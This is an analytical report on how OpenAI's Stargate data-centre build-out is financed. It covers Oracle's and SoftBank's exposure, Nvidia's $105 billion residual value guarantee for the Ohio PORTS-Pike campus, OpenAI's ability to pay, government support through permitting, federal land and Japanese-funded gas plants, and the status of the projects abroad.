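Oracle has taken on the same role on a much larger scale. Its $300 billion contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year for five years, and Oracle must pay most of the construction and chip costs before it collects the rent. Oracle owed more than $100 billion at the end of 2025. In February 2026 it said it would raise $45–50 billion during the year, about half of it from shares and similar securities.

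In November 2026 Oracle raised another $20 billion by selling debt and shares (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). On 20 November, a minute after the American markets closed, Oracle announced that it had "all the funding we need" to fulfil the OpenAI contract. It called itself the first hyperscaler to be fully funded for this investment cycle and said in advance that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, without naming any. Its shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

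Part of that funding is vendor financing, in which a supplier provides credit, investment or guarantees so that a customer can buy its products. Oracle didn't say which suppliers were involved or how much they had provided. It said its continuing private talks with vendors offered additional options that the contract did not depend on.

"Fully funded" means that Oracle can pay for its part of the deal. It doesn't mean that OpenAI can pay for its own part, and Oracle's forecasts depend on that. Oracle expects positive free cash flow (what is left of its operating cash after investment) from December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 fiscal year starts, and aims for more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. That target is only half of what OpenAI is due to pay in an average year, so a large shortfall in OpenAI's payments could wipe it out unless Oracle found other customers or cut its spending.

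Oracle leased Abilene for 15 years, but its $300 billion contract with OpenAI lasts five. If Oracle's leases on the newer campuses are as long as the one at Abilene, it will have perhaps ten years of rent left to pay when the contract ends, and the first chips will be old. Oracle will then have to persuade OpenAI to renew or find another customer.

### SoftBank's position

SoftBank has the most ways to lose, because it is OpenAI's shareholder and its landlord at the same time.

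SoftBank has also sold good assets and borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI. In April 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion. To help pay for this, it sold $9.2 billion of shares in the phone company T-Mobile US, and then its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion. In February 2026 it promised OpenAI a further $30 billion. The next month it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing.

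Asset sales of about $15 billion could not cover commitments of that size, so SoftBank has to keep borrowing, sell more assets, or try to use its OpenAI shares to raise money. All of these get harder if OpenAI is in trouble. The shares would fall, SB Energy would lose its main tenant, and SoftBank would be left with the chips at Milam County. Oracle, by contrast, has a large software business unrelated to OpenAI.

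### What the chip suppliers have promised

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have all agreed to supply OpenAI, on quite different terms.

AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI covers 6 gigawatts of chips. AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The warrants vest in stages as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which all the shares together would be worth $96 billion. In effect, AMD is giving OpenAI a discount in shares, at the expense of AMD's other shareholders. If OpenAI never installs the chips, AMD loses the sales but does not have to issue the shares.

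Broadcom agreed the same month to help develop and supply 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. It announced no investment in OpenAI and no warrants, so its exposure is that of any supplier preparing for a very large customer.

In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That December the agreement was still unsigned, according to Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t* (2025). In February 2026 Nvidia put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round instead.

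The chips counted in these gigawatts have to go into buildings, so adding these gigawatts to the capacity of the Stargate sites would count much of the same computing twice.

Nvidia's quarterly report of August 2026 lists $99 billion of equity investments in other companies and commitments to invest $25 billion more (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia also estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" brought it a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. The filing doesn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself that way. Nvidia's largest commitment to OpenAI, though, is the guarantee it signed that month, which is neither an equity investment nor a loan.

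### The PORTS-Pike deal

At PORTS-Pike, SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus and lease it directly to OpenAI, without Oracle as an intermediary. OpenAI is unprofitable and has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a company with stronger credit involved, and Nvidia took that role.

Under the deal the parties announced on 17 August 2026, OpenAI will lease about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity for 20 years (OpenAI, 2026). The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available, and says it will pay from revenue and money raised from investors. The project still depended on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

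Some reports describe the same campus as 10 gigawatts. In the joint announcement, Nvidia (2026) explains that SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation, "which results in 8 IT-GW" of computing. The other 2 gigawatts go to cooling and other overheads. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, uses the 10- and 8-gigawatt figures in consecutive sentences. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the length of the lease as ten years, but OpenAI and Nvidia both give 20.

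Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. By 1 September, when SB Energy filed to go public, the amount had grown to $3 billion in two transactions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026). One of them lets Nvidia buy shares for 10% less than the public offering price.

The filing shows how much SB Energy needed the help. It had a $430 billion backlog of data-centre contracts but no data centre in operation (Latitude Media, 2026). It was running only about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in California and Texas. It warned that there was "no assurance" that its data centres would be finished on time or at all. A different SoftBank affiliate is developing the gas plant that is supposed to power most of the campus, and no one had yet financed that plant.

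SB Energy lost $3.21 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $138.7 million, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). The loss is less alarming than it looks because most of it came from warrants, which SB Energy must count as a liability that grows as its own shares become more valuable. It gave OpenAI some of these warrants for becoming the anchor tenant at Milam County, and their estimated value rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion in June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. That rise accounts for $1.9 billion of the loss. SB Energy will book the warrants as a reduction in the rent it receives, so OpenAI is getting a rebate in its landlord's shares, much like the discount from AMD.

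### How Nvidia's guarantee works

Nvidia gave SB Energy a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the owner of an asset if it turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares it to a car lease, where someone bears the risk that the returned car sells for less than expected. Nvidia's guarantees cover the land, power and shell for the first 4.25 IT gigawatts, in nine phases, and total at most $105 billion. Nvidia can choose whether to extend its support to the remaining 3.75 gigawatts or so.

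Nvidia attached a template of the contract to its quarterly report, with many terms blacked out. Each guarantee takes effect when the lease on its building begins.

1. OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses payments, fails to put this right in the time allowed, and SB Energy intends to end the lease.
2. SB Energy notifies Nvidia, which has a set period to check that the conditions are met. Nvidia pays certain costs in the meantime.
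3. Nvidia chooses what happens next. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have the site sold, or let the lease end. It can also put off the choice for up to a year, if it covers specified costs while it waits.
4. If the new tenant or buyer brings in less than the guaranteed value, Nvidia pays the difference, up to the cap.

The formal tenant is an affiliate of OpenAI, and the affiliate's parent company guarantees its obligations under the lease. While SB Energy claims from Nvidia, it must also pursue the parent company and any relevant insurance, and whatever it collects from them reduces the maximum Nvidia can owe. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for any payments it makes.

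The Next Web's headline slightly oversimplifies the guarantees, which Nvidia's filing describes as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments". Nvidia's blog post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* mentions both these payments and a commitment on residual value. So Nvidia is backing some of the rent as well as the buildings, though nowhere near all of OpenAI's obligations.

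Nvidia blacked out the formula for its payment and left out the schedule of guaranteed values. The basic sum is still simple enough to work through with invented figures:

Nvidia's payment = guaranteed value − what the site brings in (or zero, if the site brings in more)

Suppose all nine buildings are open, their guaranteed values add up to the full $105 billion, and OpenAI becomes insolvent. No suitable tenant comes forward, so Nvidia has SB Energy sell the buildings. A buyer pays $61 billion, and the sale costs $1 billion, leaving $60 billion. Nvidia then owes the remaining $45 billion of the guarantee. It can claim this back from OpenAI, but if OpenAI's creditors recover 10% of what they are owed, Nvidia gets $4.5 billion and loses $40.5 billion.

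The result depends heavily on when OpenAI leaves and on what anyone will pay for the site. The table uses the same method, and all its values except the $105 billion are again invented.

| When OpenAI leaves | Guaranteed value | Net sale proceeds | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three buildings open | $35 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| All nine open, fair demand | $105 billion | $60 billion | $45 billion |
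| All nine open, almost no demand | $105 billion | $10 billion | $95 billion |
| Ten years on, weak demand | $55 billion | $40 billion | $15 billion |
| Ten years on, good demand | $55 billion | $60 billion | Nothing |

The guaranteed value falls as OpenAI's rent pays off the buildings. The guarantee ends after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating or provides suitable bank backing.

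SB Energy and its lenders still carry a good deal of risk. The shortfall payment can't come due until a building is ready for service, so the guarantee protects them much less if OpenAI fails during construction. The form also defines a termination payment for that earlier period, but its terms are redacted. The second half of the campus has no guarantee yet, and the guarantees don't cover the chips, which will cost more than the buildings.

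The cap seems high. At $105 billion for 4.25 IT gigawatts, it comes to nearly $25 billion per gigawatt, against the $9–11 billion that Cleanview gives for an ordinary building with power. Part of the gap comes from the difference between IT power and whole-site power. The guaranteed value also includes power and transmission costs, which are large at a site that needs new plants and new lines.

### Why Nvidia agreed

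In return, Nvidia's contract reserves the site for Nvidia computing hardware for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out that this shuts AMD and Broadcom out of the largest campus in OpenAI's pipeline. OpenAI has agreed to take 16 gigawatts of chips from those two companies and will have to put them elsewhere.

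Nvidia expects $150–200 billion in revenue from each generation of its systems at the first 4.25 gigawatts, and the site could go through several generations in 20 years. At Nvidia's 75% gross margin, a single generation would earn it $112–150 billion before other expenses, which exceeds the most it could owe under the guarantees.

The comparison somewhat overstates what Nvidia gains from the deal. Nvidia says its supply is constrained, so for now it could probably sell many of the same chips to other buyers. If those chips would have sold anyway, the guarantee has earned Nvidia only the extra sales, which may be a small part of the total.

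Nvidia could also afford to pay. At the end of July 2026 it held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities, and its net profit for the previous three months was $59.7 billion. But an OpenAI insolvency would probably also reduce Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its investments, so Nvidia would have to pay the guarantee in a much worse quarter than the one it has just reported. Increases in the value of shares it holds contributed $23.7 billion to its pre-tax profit in the first half of its fiscal year, about a sixth of the total, and these gains can reverse.

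Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day when the Wall Street Journal reported in July that the company might guarantee about $250 billion for the site, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-August Nvidia had cut the plan to under $120 billion and to half the campus to address worries about its own exposure, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*, which cites the Journal. The final $105 billion therefore came as a relief, but it is still 30 times the $3.5 billion maximum on all of Nvidia's earlier similar guarantees.

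### Can OpenAI pay?

By its own figures, OpenAI's revenue in early 2026 would not have covered what it had ordered. It said in March that it was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year.

The next largest bill can be roughly estimated from SB Energy's $430 billion backlog of data-centre contracts, which covers nearly 9 gigawatts, almost all of it for OpenAI. If that sum is spread evenly over 20 years, OpenAI will owe about $21 billion a year once everything is open. This mainly covers the sites, and at PORTS-Pike someone must also buy the chips. Filling all 8 gigawatts there once would cost $280–375 billion at Nvidia's prices. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) cites a Journal report of separate talks about financing up to $350 billion of chips for the site, which is consistent with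 that range.

Nvidia estimates its total sales opportunity with OpenAI at roughly $600 billion through 2030. This figure overlaps with the Oracle contract, because Oracle buys Nvidia chips and passes the cost on to OpenAI. The average yearly payment to Oracle alone is two and a half times OpenAI's annual revenue as of March.

This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI will default. Its revenue has been growing fast. Friar said in January that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier. If it more than tripled again, it would exceed the average Oracle bill, though OpenAI would still have staff and other suppliers to pay. The March figure is also old, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI told investors in August that its business revenue had overtaken its consumer revenue.

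Second, the bills arrive gradually. OpenAI owes SB Energy nothing for a building until it is finished, so construction delays postpone the rent. The 20-year lease starts with 800 megawatts in 2028, when the yearly payment would be about $2 billion at the rate implied by the backlog.

Third, OpenAI can raise money from investors. The round it closed in March brought commitments of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That would cover two years of average payments to Oracle if OpenAI spent it on nothing else. Raising more would depend on investors still believing in the company's growth.

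If OpenAI runs into trouble, the most likely result is probably a renegotiation rather than insolvency. OpenAI might ask to delay a building, take fewer chips or pay less for a while. A landlord with a single tenant and no obvious replacement has good reason to agree. SB Energy warns investors that it depends substantially on OpenAI, according to TechRepublic. The guarantees offer only partial protection in a renegotiation, because Nvidia pays only after a default.

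### Is the financing circular?

Critics call these arrangements circular because the same few companies act as investor, supplier, customer and guarantor. Axios (2026) describes SB Energy as "awash in a sea of circular financing". Nvidia owns part of both OpenAI and SB Energy, and it guarantees SB Energy's buildings so that OpenAI can fill them with Nvidia chips. OpenAI owns part of SB Energy, holds warrants in it, and rents from it. SB Energy has promised to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software by 2028.

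Nvidia denies the charge, saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It compares the guarantee to the deposits and commitments it makes to secure memory and factory space, which it must also arrange years before the sales come in. If OpenAI leaves, Nvidia expects to find another tenant, because its chips all run the same software and suit cloud companies, other AI developers and ordinary businesses. Morningstar's *Nvidia* was also favourable when the larger guarantee was under discussion, arguing that such backstops would let Nvidia sell more equipment and encourage more use of AI.

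State of AI argues that this reply misses the point, because it was Nvidia's credit that persuaded lenders to finance the building, and nobody doubted that OpenAI's name was on the lease. In its view, the guarantee works as a substitute for a good credit rating, since it ends when OpenAI earns one. State of AI also criticises OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia, which comes due only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent.

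The complaint that Nvidia is paying for its own sales, and that the demand therefore isn't real, is mostly wrong for OpenAI so far. Nvidia's $30 billion investment is 5% of the $600 billion in sales it hopes for, and the guarantee gives OpenAI no cash unless things go badly. The rest of the money has to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors and lenders. If they stop providing it, Nvidia's money will be far too little to keep the purchases going.

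The complaint fits another of Nvidia's programmes better. Nvidia has promised $36 billion, typically over six years, to rent computing capacity from cloud companies that buy its chips. The cloud companies can take the capacity back whenever another customer will pay more, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the capacity. If no one else rents it, Nvidia takes the place of the missing customer and rents the chips it sold.

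The other complaint, about risk, is much harder to answer. The companies are so linked that a single failure would hurt all of them. Nvidia's argument that another tenant would take the site is a good one in today's market, and Abilene offers some evidence for it. When OpenAI and Oracle gave up the expansion there, Microsoft took it within weeks. But OpenAI was healthy then, demand for compute exceeded supply, and the project was well under a gigawatt. The guarantee matters only if OpenAI has failed, and whatever caused that would probably have hurt demand from other AI companies too. Somebody would then have to take over 4.25 gigawatts in rural Ohio, and State of AI observes that nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of that size.

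Nvidia's guarantee moves the risk of being wrong about OpenAI's demand from lenders to Nvidia's shareholders, who are at least well paid for taking risks on AI. The demand can still be real. The arrangement would be more worrying if Nvidia gave many such guarantees, even if each were sensible on its own, and it may be moving in that direction. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements with several large investors, including BlackRock, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The investors are to assess and fund the projects themselves, but Nvidia may provide "limited residual-value support" for some of them.

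### Borrowing after the autumn fall in AI shares

Doubts about Nvidia's credit began before AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. In July, worries about circular financing pushed the price of insuring Nvidia's debt with credit-default swaps to a record, according to The Next Web. Nvidia could still borrow cheaply, and in June had sold ten-year bonds with an interest rate of 4.95%.

When a company's share price falls, borrowing becomes more expensive because lenders see a smaller cushion of shareholders' money to absorb losses before they lose their own. If the company sells shares instead, it has to give up more of itself to raise the same amount. Oracle was exposed to both effects in November. Its $20 billion raise shows that investors were still willing to fund a company closely tied to OpenAI, though presumably on worse terms than they would have offered in the summer.

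SB Energy is in a weaker position. Bankers had hoped to raise $5–7 billion by listing it in the autumn, but in October the company was considering waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. The delay also affects Nvidia's $3 billion investment, because the two transactions behind it were connected to the listing.

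Abilene's developers arranged their loans before the fall, but most of PORTS-Pike's borrowing is still to come. Suppose SB Energy borrows $80 billion for the first half of the campus. Each extra percentage point of interest would cost it $800 million a year, or about 8% of the roughly $10 billion in rent that its backlog implies for that half. Unless the lease lets SB Energy pass this on to OpenAI, it would reduce SB Energy's margin, and a few points could leave too little to attract investors. Nvidia's guarantee should keep the rate down once the buildings are open. Until then, SB Energy has to persuade lenders to finance construction for a tenant that isn't yet paying. It also lacked a definitive agreement with Pike County (2026) in mid-November, when the county was still seeking public comment before it could reach one.

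## What has government done for Stargate?

The federal government put no money into the plan Trump announced in January 2025. The launch statement named only the four founders as equity funders, as Just Security noted that week. Of the four, only Abu Dhabi's MGX brought government money. Federal help came later, and most of it went to the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio.

| Kind of support | What Stargate got | Who gave it | Could rivals have it too? |
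|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A launch at the White House | Trump | Only if the president chose |
| Permits and orders | Faster federal reviews | Trump and federal agencies | Yes, and a Virginia data centre got them first |
| Land | Part of a former uranium plant in Ohio | Department of Energy | Yes, at other sites, through tenders |
| Money or credit | Japanese loans for a gas plant in Ohio, but no federal guarantee | Japan's state bank and commercial banks, after Trump chose the project | Yes for power plants, if the president selects them |
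| Diplomacy | The trade deal behind those loans, and chip export approvals for the Emirates | White House and Commerce Department | Partly |

Trump's endorsement cost the government nothing, and the deal was already under way when he gave it. The Washington Post reported three days after the launch that OpenAI and other companies had been working on the deal months before he won the election, which fits the construction dates at Abilene. It's hard to say how much the endorsement helped. It may have helped with local officials and investors, but lenders still later refused to finance data centres that OpenAI would own.

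### From emergency powers to an ordinary order

Trump declared a national energy emergency the day before he promised emergency declarations for Stargate, but it covered energy projects in general. On 23 July 2025, he issued an ordinary executive order for data centres rather than an emergency declaration. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), names neither Stargate nor OpenAI.

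A data centre qualifies for help under the order if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. The big Stargate campuses easily qualify, but so would any campus large enough to be useful to a rival frontier developer. Four cabinet secretaries can also designate other projects at their discretion. That leaves room for favouritism, though a company building at this scale would qualify without it.

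The order directs agencies to create new exemptions from environmental review, ease pollution rules that slow construction, and offer federal land. It also directs the Commerce Department to set up financial support, which "could include loans and loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives, and offtake agreements". If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the aid alone does not trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act.

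A week before leaving office, Joe Biden had already signed an order to lease Defense and Energy Department sites for gigawatt-scale data centres with new clean power. Trump's order revoked Biden's but kept the offer of federal land, and its list of eligible power equipment includes gas turbines and coal. The Ohio campus, which is to run mostly on gas, would have been a poor fit for Biden's order.

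This did little for the first Stargate sites. Construction in Abilene had begun a year before Trump signed the order, and a federal order could not stop New Mexico's Land Office from blocking the gas pipeline to Project Jupiter.

PORTS-Pike has gained more. In June 2026 it entered FAST-41, a federal programme created in 2015 that gives large projects a public permitting timetable and one agency to coordinate the others. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) calls it the first project in the programme's category for high-performance computing. Another data centre project, the developer QTS's expansion near Richmond, Virginia, had already entered the programme in April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026).

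FAST-41 doesn't waive any environmental law. SB Energy still needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers and must address wetlands and rules protecting bats. It applied on 27 May 2026, and the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) gave 29 January 2027 as the estimated end of the federal process. Federal review of what may become the world's largest AI campus would then take eight months. State regulators work on a separate schedule. In July, Ohio's environmental agency found a water-quality filing for the project incomplete and asked for more information, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*.

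### The guarantee that OpenAI asked for, or didn't

The order's mention of loan guarantees attracted little notice until OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the subject at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025. She said OpenAI was looking for help from banks, private equity and perhaps government. Asked whether she meant a federal subsidy, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Such a guarantee would have made borrowing cheaper by moving the lenders' risk to taxpayers.

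Friar withdrew the remark that night. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that governments should not pick winners or losers. He added that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

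OpenAI had sent a letter to the White House science office on 27 October asking for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, which is consistent with Altman's account. But it also asked the administration to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a 35% tax credit for building chip factories, to cover AI servers, AI data centres and grid equipment. OpenAI therefore wanted the government to pay part of the cost of data centres like its own, though it was not asking the government to guarantee its debts.

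A 35% credit on everything, chips included, would have been worth about $13 billion per gigawatt at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, or $133 billion for the 10 gigawatts that Stargate had promised. A credit on the powered building alone would have been worth $3–4 billion per gigawatt at Cleanview's prices.

But the credit would not have favoured OpenAI over its rivals. Tax credits go to whoever makes the investment. At the Stargate sites that is Oracle, SoftBank and the developers, so OpenAI would have benefited only through lower rent. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own most of their data centres and would have collected the credit themselves.

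Sacks ruled out a bailout, but Trump's July order still allowed the Commerce Department to offer guarantees to any qualifying data centre. The question of government guarantees became less pressing at PORTS-Pike in August 2026, when Nvidia agreed to give part of the campus the kind of credit support that Friar had described.

### Federal land in Ohio

PORTS-Pike is the strongest case of direct government support for Stargate. The name comes from the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Pike County, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War. The Department of Energy still owns the site and has spent years taking the plant apart and cleaning up the land.

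In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced that it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy for a data-centre campus. In return, SB Energy will pay to speed up the cleanup, according to a department fact sheet (Department of Energy, 2026). It has also agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines and substations, built with the utility AEP Ohio, and to offer its spare power to the grid. The fact sheet doesn't give the rent, so it's unclear whether the rent is low.

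It is also unclear how much of the campus will stand on federal land. Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) described the whole complex as being on federally owned land. But SB Energy's application to the permitting programme, *Portsmouth Data Center*, placed it on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the government's site. OpenAI describes a mixture of federal and private land. The federal permitting page so far covers only two data-centre buildings, on 1,300 acres of private land, so the first phase's buildings may use little or no federal land. The project does expect to use the department's existing water system.

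The Commerce Department runs the investment programme that is supposed to pay for the gas plant for Stargate's power supply. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the plant as a result of Trump's trade policy.

### Does Japan pay for the gas plant?

Japan has agreed to pay for the gas plant, which is planned to generate 9.2 gigawatts and cost $33.3 billion, but has so far lent only a small part of that sum. In its application, SB Energy wrote that it expected no federal financing for the data centre, but that the Commerce Department had awarded funding to the gas plant under the trade agreement with Japan.

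In that agreement, reached in July 2025, Japan accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States, instead of the 25% Trump had threatened, and pledged to invest $550 billion. The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* sets out how the money will be invested. A committee under the commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president selects them. Japan then has at least 45 business days to pay. It may refuse, but it would then receive a smaller share of the returns, and Trump could raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The United States sets up and controls a separate company for each investment. It also intends to find federal land for projects, speed up their permits and look for customers where it can.

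The US and Japanese governments split each project's cash equally until each has received a set amount, which is a yearly repayment of Japan's money plus interest. The United States receives 90% of anything above that.

The repayment terms could make the plant's electricity expensive. Suppose Japan funds the full $33.3 billion and is repaid over 20 years at 5% interest, ignoring taxes. In the first full year, Japan is due $1.7 billion of principal and $1.7 billion of interest. Because Japan gets half of each payout, the plant must pay out about $6.7 billion for Japan to receive its $3.3 billion. Running at its full 9.2 gigawatts all year, the plant would produce about 81 million megawatt-hours, so the payments would come to about $83 per megawatt-hour before the cost of gas. Unpaid amounts carry over, so Japan may instead wait longer for its money. Either way, the government has arranged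 access to capital for Stargate, but it is not clear that the power will be cheap.

On 17 April 2026 the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state bank, signed a loan of about $630 million as part of a $1.885 billion package with commercial banks. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026) calls this the initial investment in the project, and *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment* identifies the plant as the one in Ohio. The package covers less than 6% of the cost. In September SB Energy was still telling investors that the plant had no financing, presumably because so much of the cost remained unfunded.

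The builders are also starting smaller, with a plant of up to about 2 gigawatts that is now going through Ohio's approval process. Construction is due to start in early 2027, and the first power is due in the third quarter of 2028. The memorandum isn't legally binding, and it provides for new investments only until 19 January 2029, the last full day of Trump's term. Most of the campus is due after that date.

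### OpenAI's requests after the midterms

By November 2026 OpenAI was asking government for something different. On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data-centre construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days later OpenAI published a set of pledges and a policy paper (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*).

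OpenAI repeated its January promise to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need. It added financial assurances to protect other electricity users if it cancels or delays a project, and said it would cut its power use when the grid is strained. It also promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements to keep local officials quiet about its plans, except to protect security information and trade secrets.

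The policy paper asks lawmakers to require everyone to do some of this, by limiting such agreements and making developers cover their electricity costs. The only help it requests is incentives for AI companies that lower their power use at peak times. These requests are much more modest than the 35% tax credit. They also suit OpenAI, because a rule it has already promised to follow adds little to its obligations and binds any competitor that hasn't made the same promise. Google and Anthropic had made similar promises about electricity costs, so that rule would probably burden smaller builders most.

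### Is Stargate a national champion?

A national champion is a company that a state deliberately backs to lead an industry. The case for calling Stargate one rests mostly on Ohio. Trump selected the gas plant, which took $33 billion of the first $36 billion he assigned from the Japanese fund. The decision came from the top, and PJM, which runs the regional grid, did not know about the plant before the administration announced it, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. Two days later, local officials still had no information about its location. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) calls the arrangement a "unique public-private partnership" and mentions no competition for the land.

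Elsewhere the department has used tenders. In 2025 it chose four other sites for private AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, it invited American companies to propose leases that they would fund. In July 2026 the engineering contractor Amentum won a competition for the right to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina for a one-gigawatt data centre with its own power. The NNSA (2026), the part of the department that runs the site, stressed that this was not yet a final award. SB Energy had its deal for a campus ten times the size four months earlier.

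The Japanese fund has spread its money more widely since its first round. The second round includes up to $33 billion for gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas and up to $40 billion for small nuclear reactors in Alabama and Tennessee, according to ExecutiveGov. JBIC's first loans for the Pennsylvania and Texas plants, about $801 million and $739 million, were each larger than its first loan for Ohio. Those plants may well serve OpenAI's rivals. But none of these awards gives another frontier developer both federal land and a state-backed power plant for a single campus, as OpenAI is due to get at PORTS-Pike.

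If there is a champion in Ohio, it is SoftBank, which had the land and the promise of Japanese money by March 2026. OpenAI did not sign its lease until August, but the delay matters less because it had owned part of SB Energy since January and was the obvious tenant. Still, the government's support is attached to the site. If OpenAI failed, SB Energy's affiliate would keep the federal lease, the gas plant would still be connected to the grid, and another AI company could move in.

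The rest of Stargate fits the second reading much better, as a private project using policies that are open to its rivals. Abilene and the five campuses under construction are on ordinary commercial terms, with private owners and loans, and the July order helps them no more than it helps a Google or Meta campus of the same size. If the government had chosen OpenAI as its champion, it would also have had a strong reason to guarantee the company's debts, or at least to leave that possibility open. When Friar raised the idea of a guarantee, the administration rejected it within a day, on the grounds that the country could do without OpenAI.

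## What became of the projects abroad?

No Stargate data centre outside the United States was known to be running by late November 2026. The largest, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, was under construction and had already missed one opening date. In April 2026 OpenAI paused its British project, and Microsoft took the Norwegian capacity OpenAI had been negotiating for. Most of the other countries have either a letter of intent or a software agreement that doesn't involve a Stargate data centre.

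### What OpenAI for Countries offers

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 and said it wanted to begin with ten projects. It offered to help governments build data centres in their own countries, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and set up funds for local start-ups. Partner countries were to help pay for this and invest in the wider Stargate project, so some of the foreign money would go to American sites.

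A host country mostly provides land, electricity, permits and a local company that can raise capital. OpenAI brings its models, the Stargate name and an expectation that it will rent some of the capacity, as it does in the United States. The chips generally belong to neither OpenAI nor the host government. G42, the Emirati AI company that helped found MGX, probably owns them in Abu Dhabi, and Nscale, a British neocloud, owns them in Norway.

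Many of the agreements involve no data centre, although the programme advertised data centres at its launch. When OpenAI announced its Norwegian project, it also mentioned a deal to put ChatGPT in Estonia's secondary schools and a memorandum with the British government about adopting AI. The newest agreement, with Chile, dates from 17 November 2026. OpenAI will help train civil servants and support start-ups there in using its products, and a US Commerce Department export programme is backing the partnership. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the deal is non-binding and sets no investment.

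### The Abu Dhabi campus

The American and Emirati governments unveiled the Abu Dhabi project in May 2025, during a visit by Trump. They planned a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States, with G42 leading a group of American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

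Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of this campus. G42 is building it through its data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Nvidia supplies the computers and Cisco the networking, according to Converge Digest, and SoftBank is also involved. The other 4 gigawatts are not reserved for OpenAI. In October 2025 Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, said the company was in "deep discussions" about them with other American hyperscalers, according to *From Oil to AI* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

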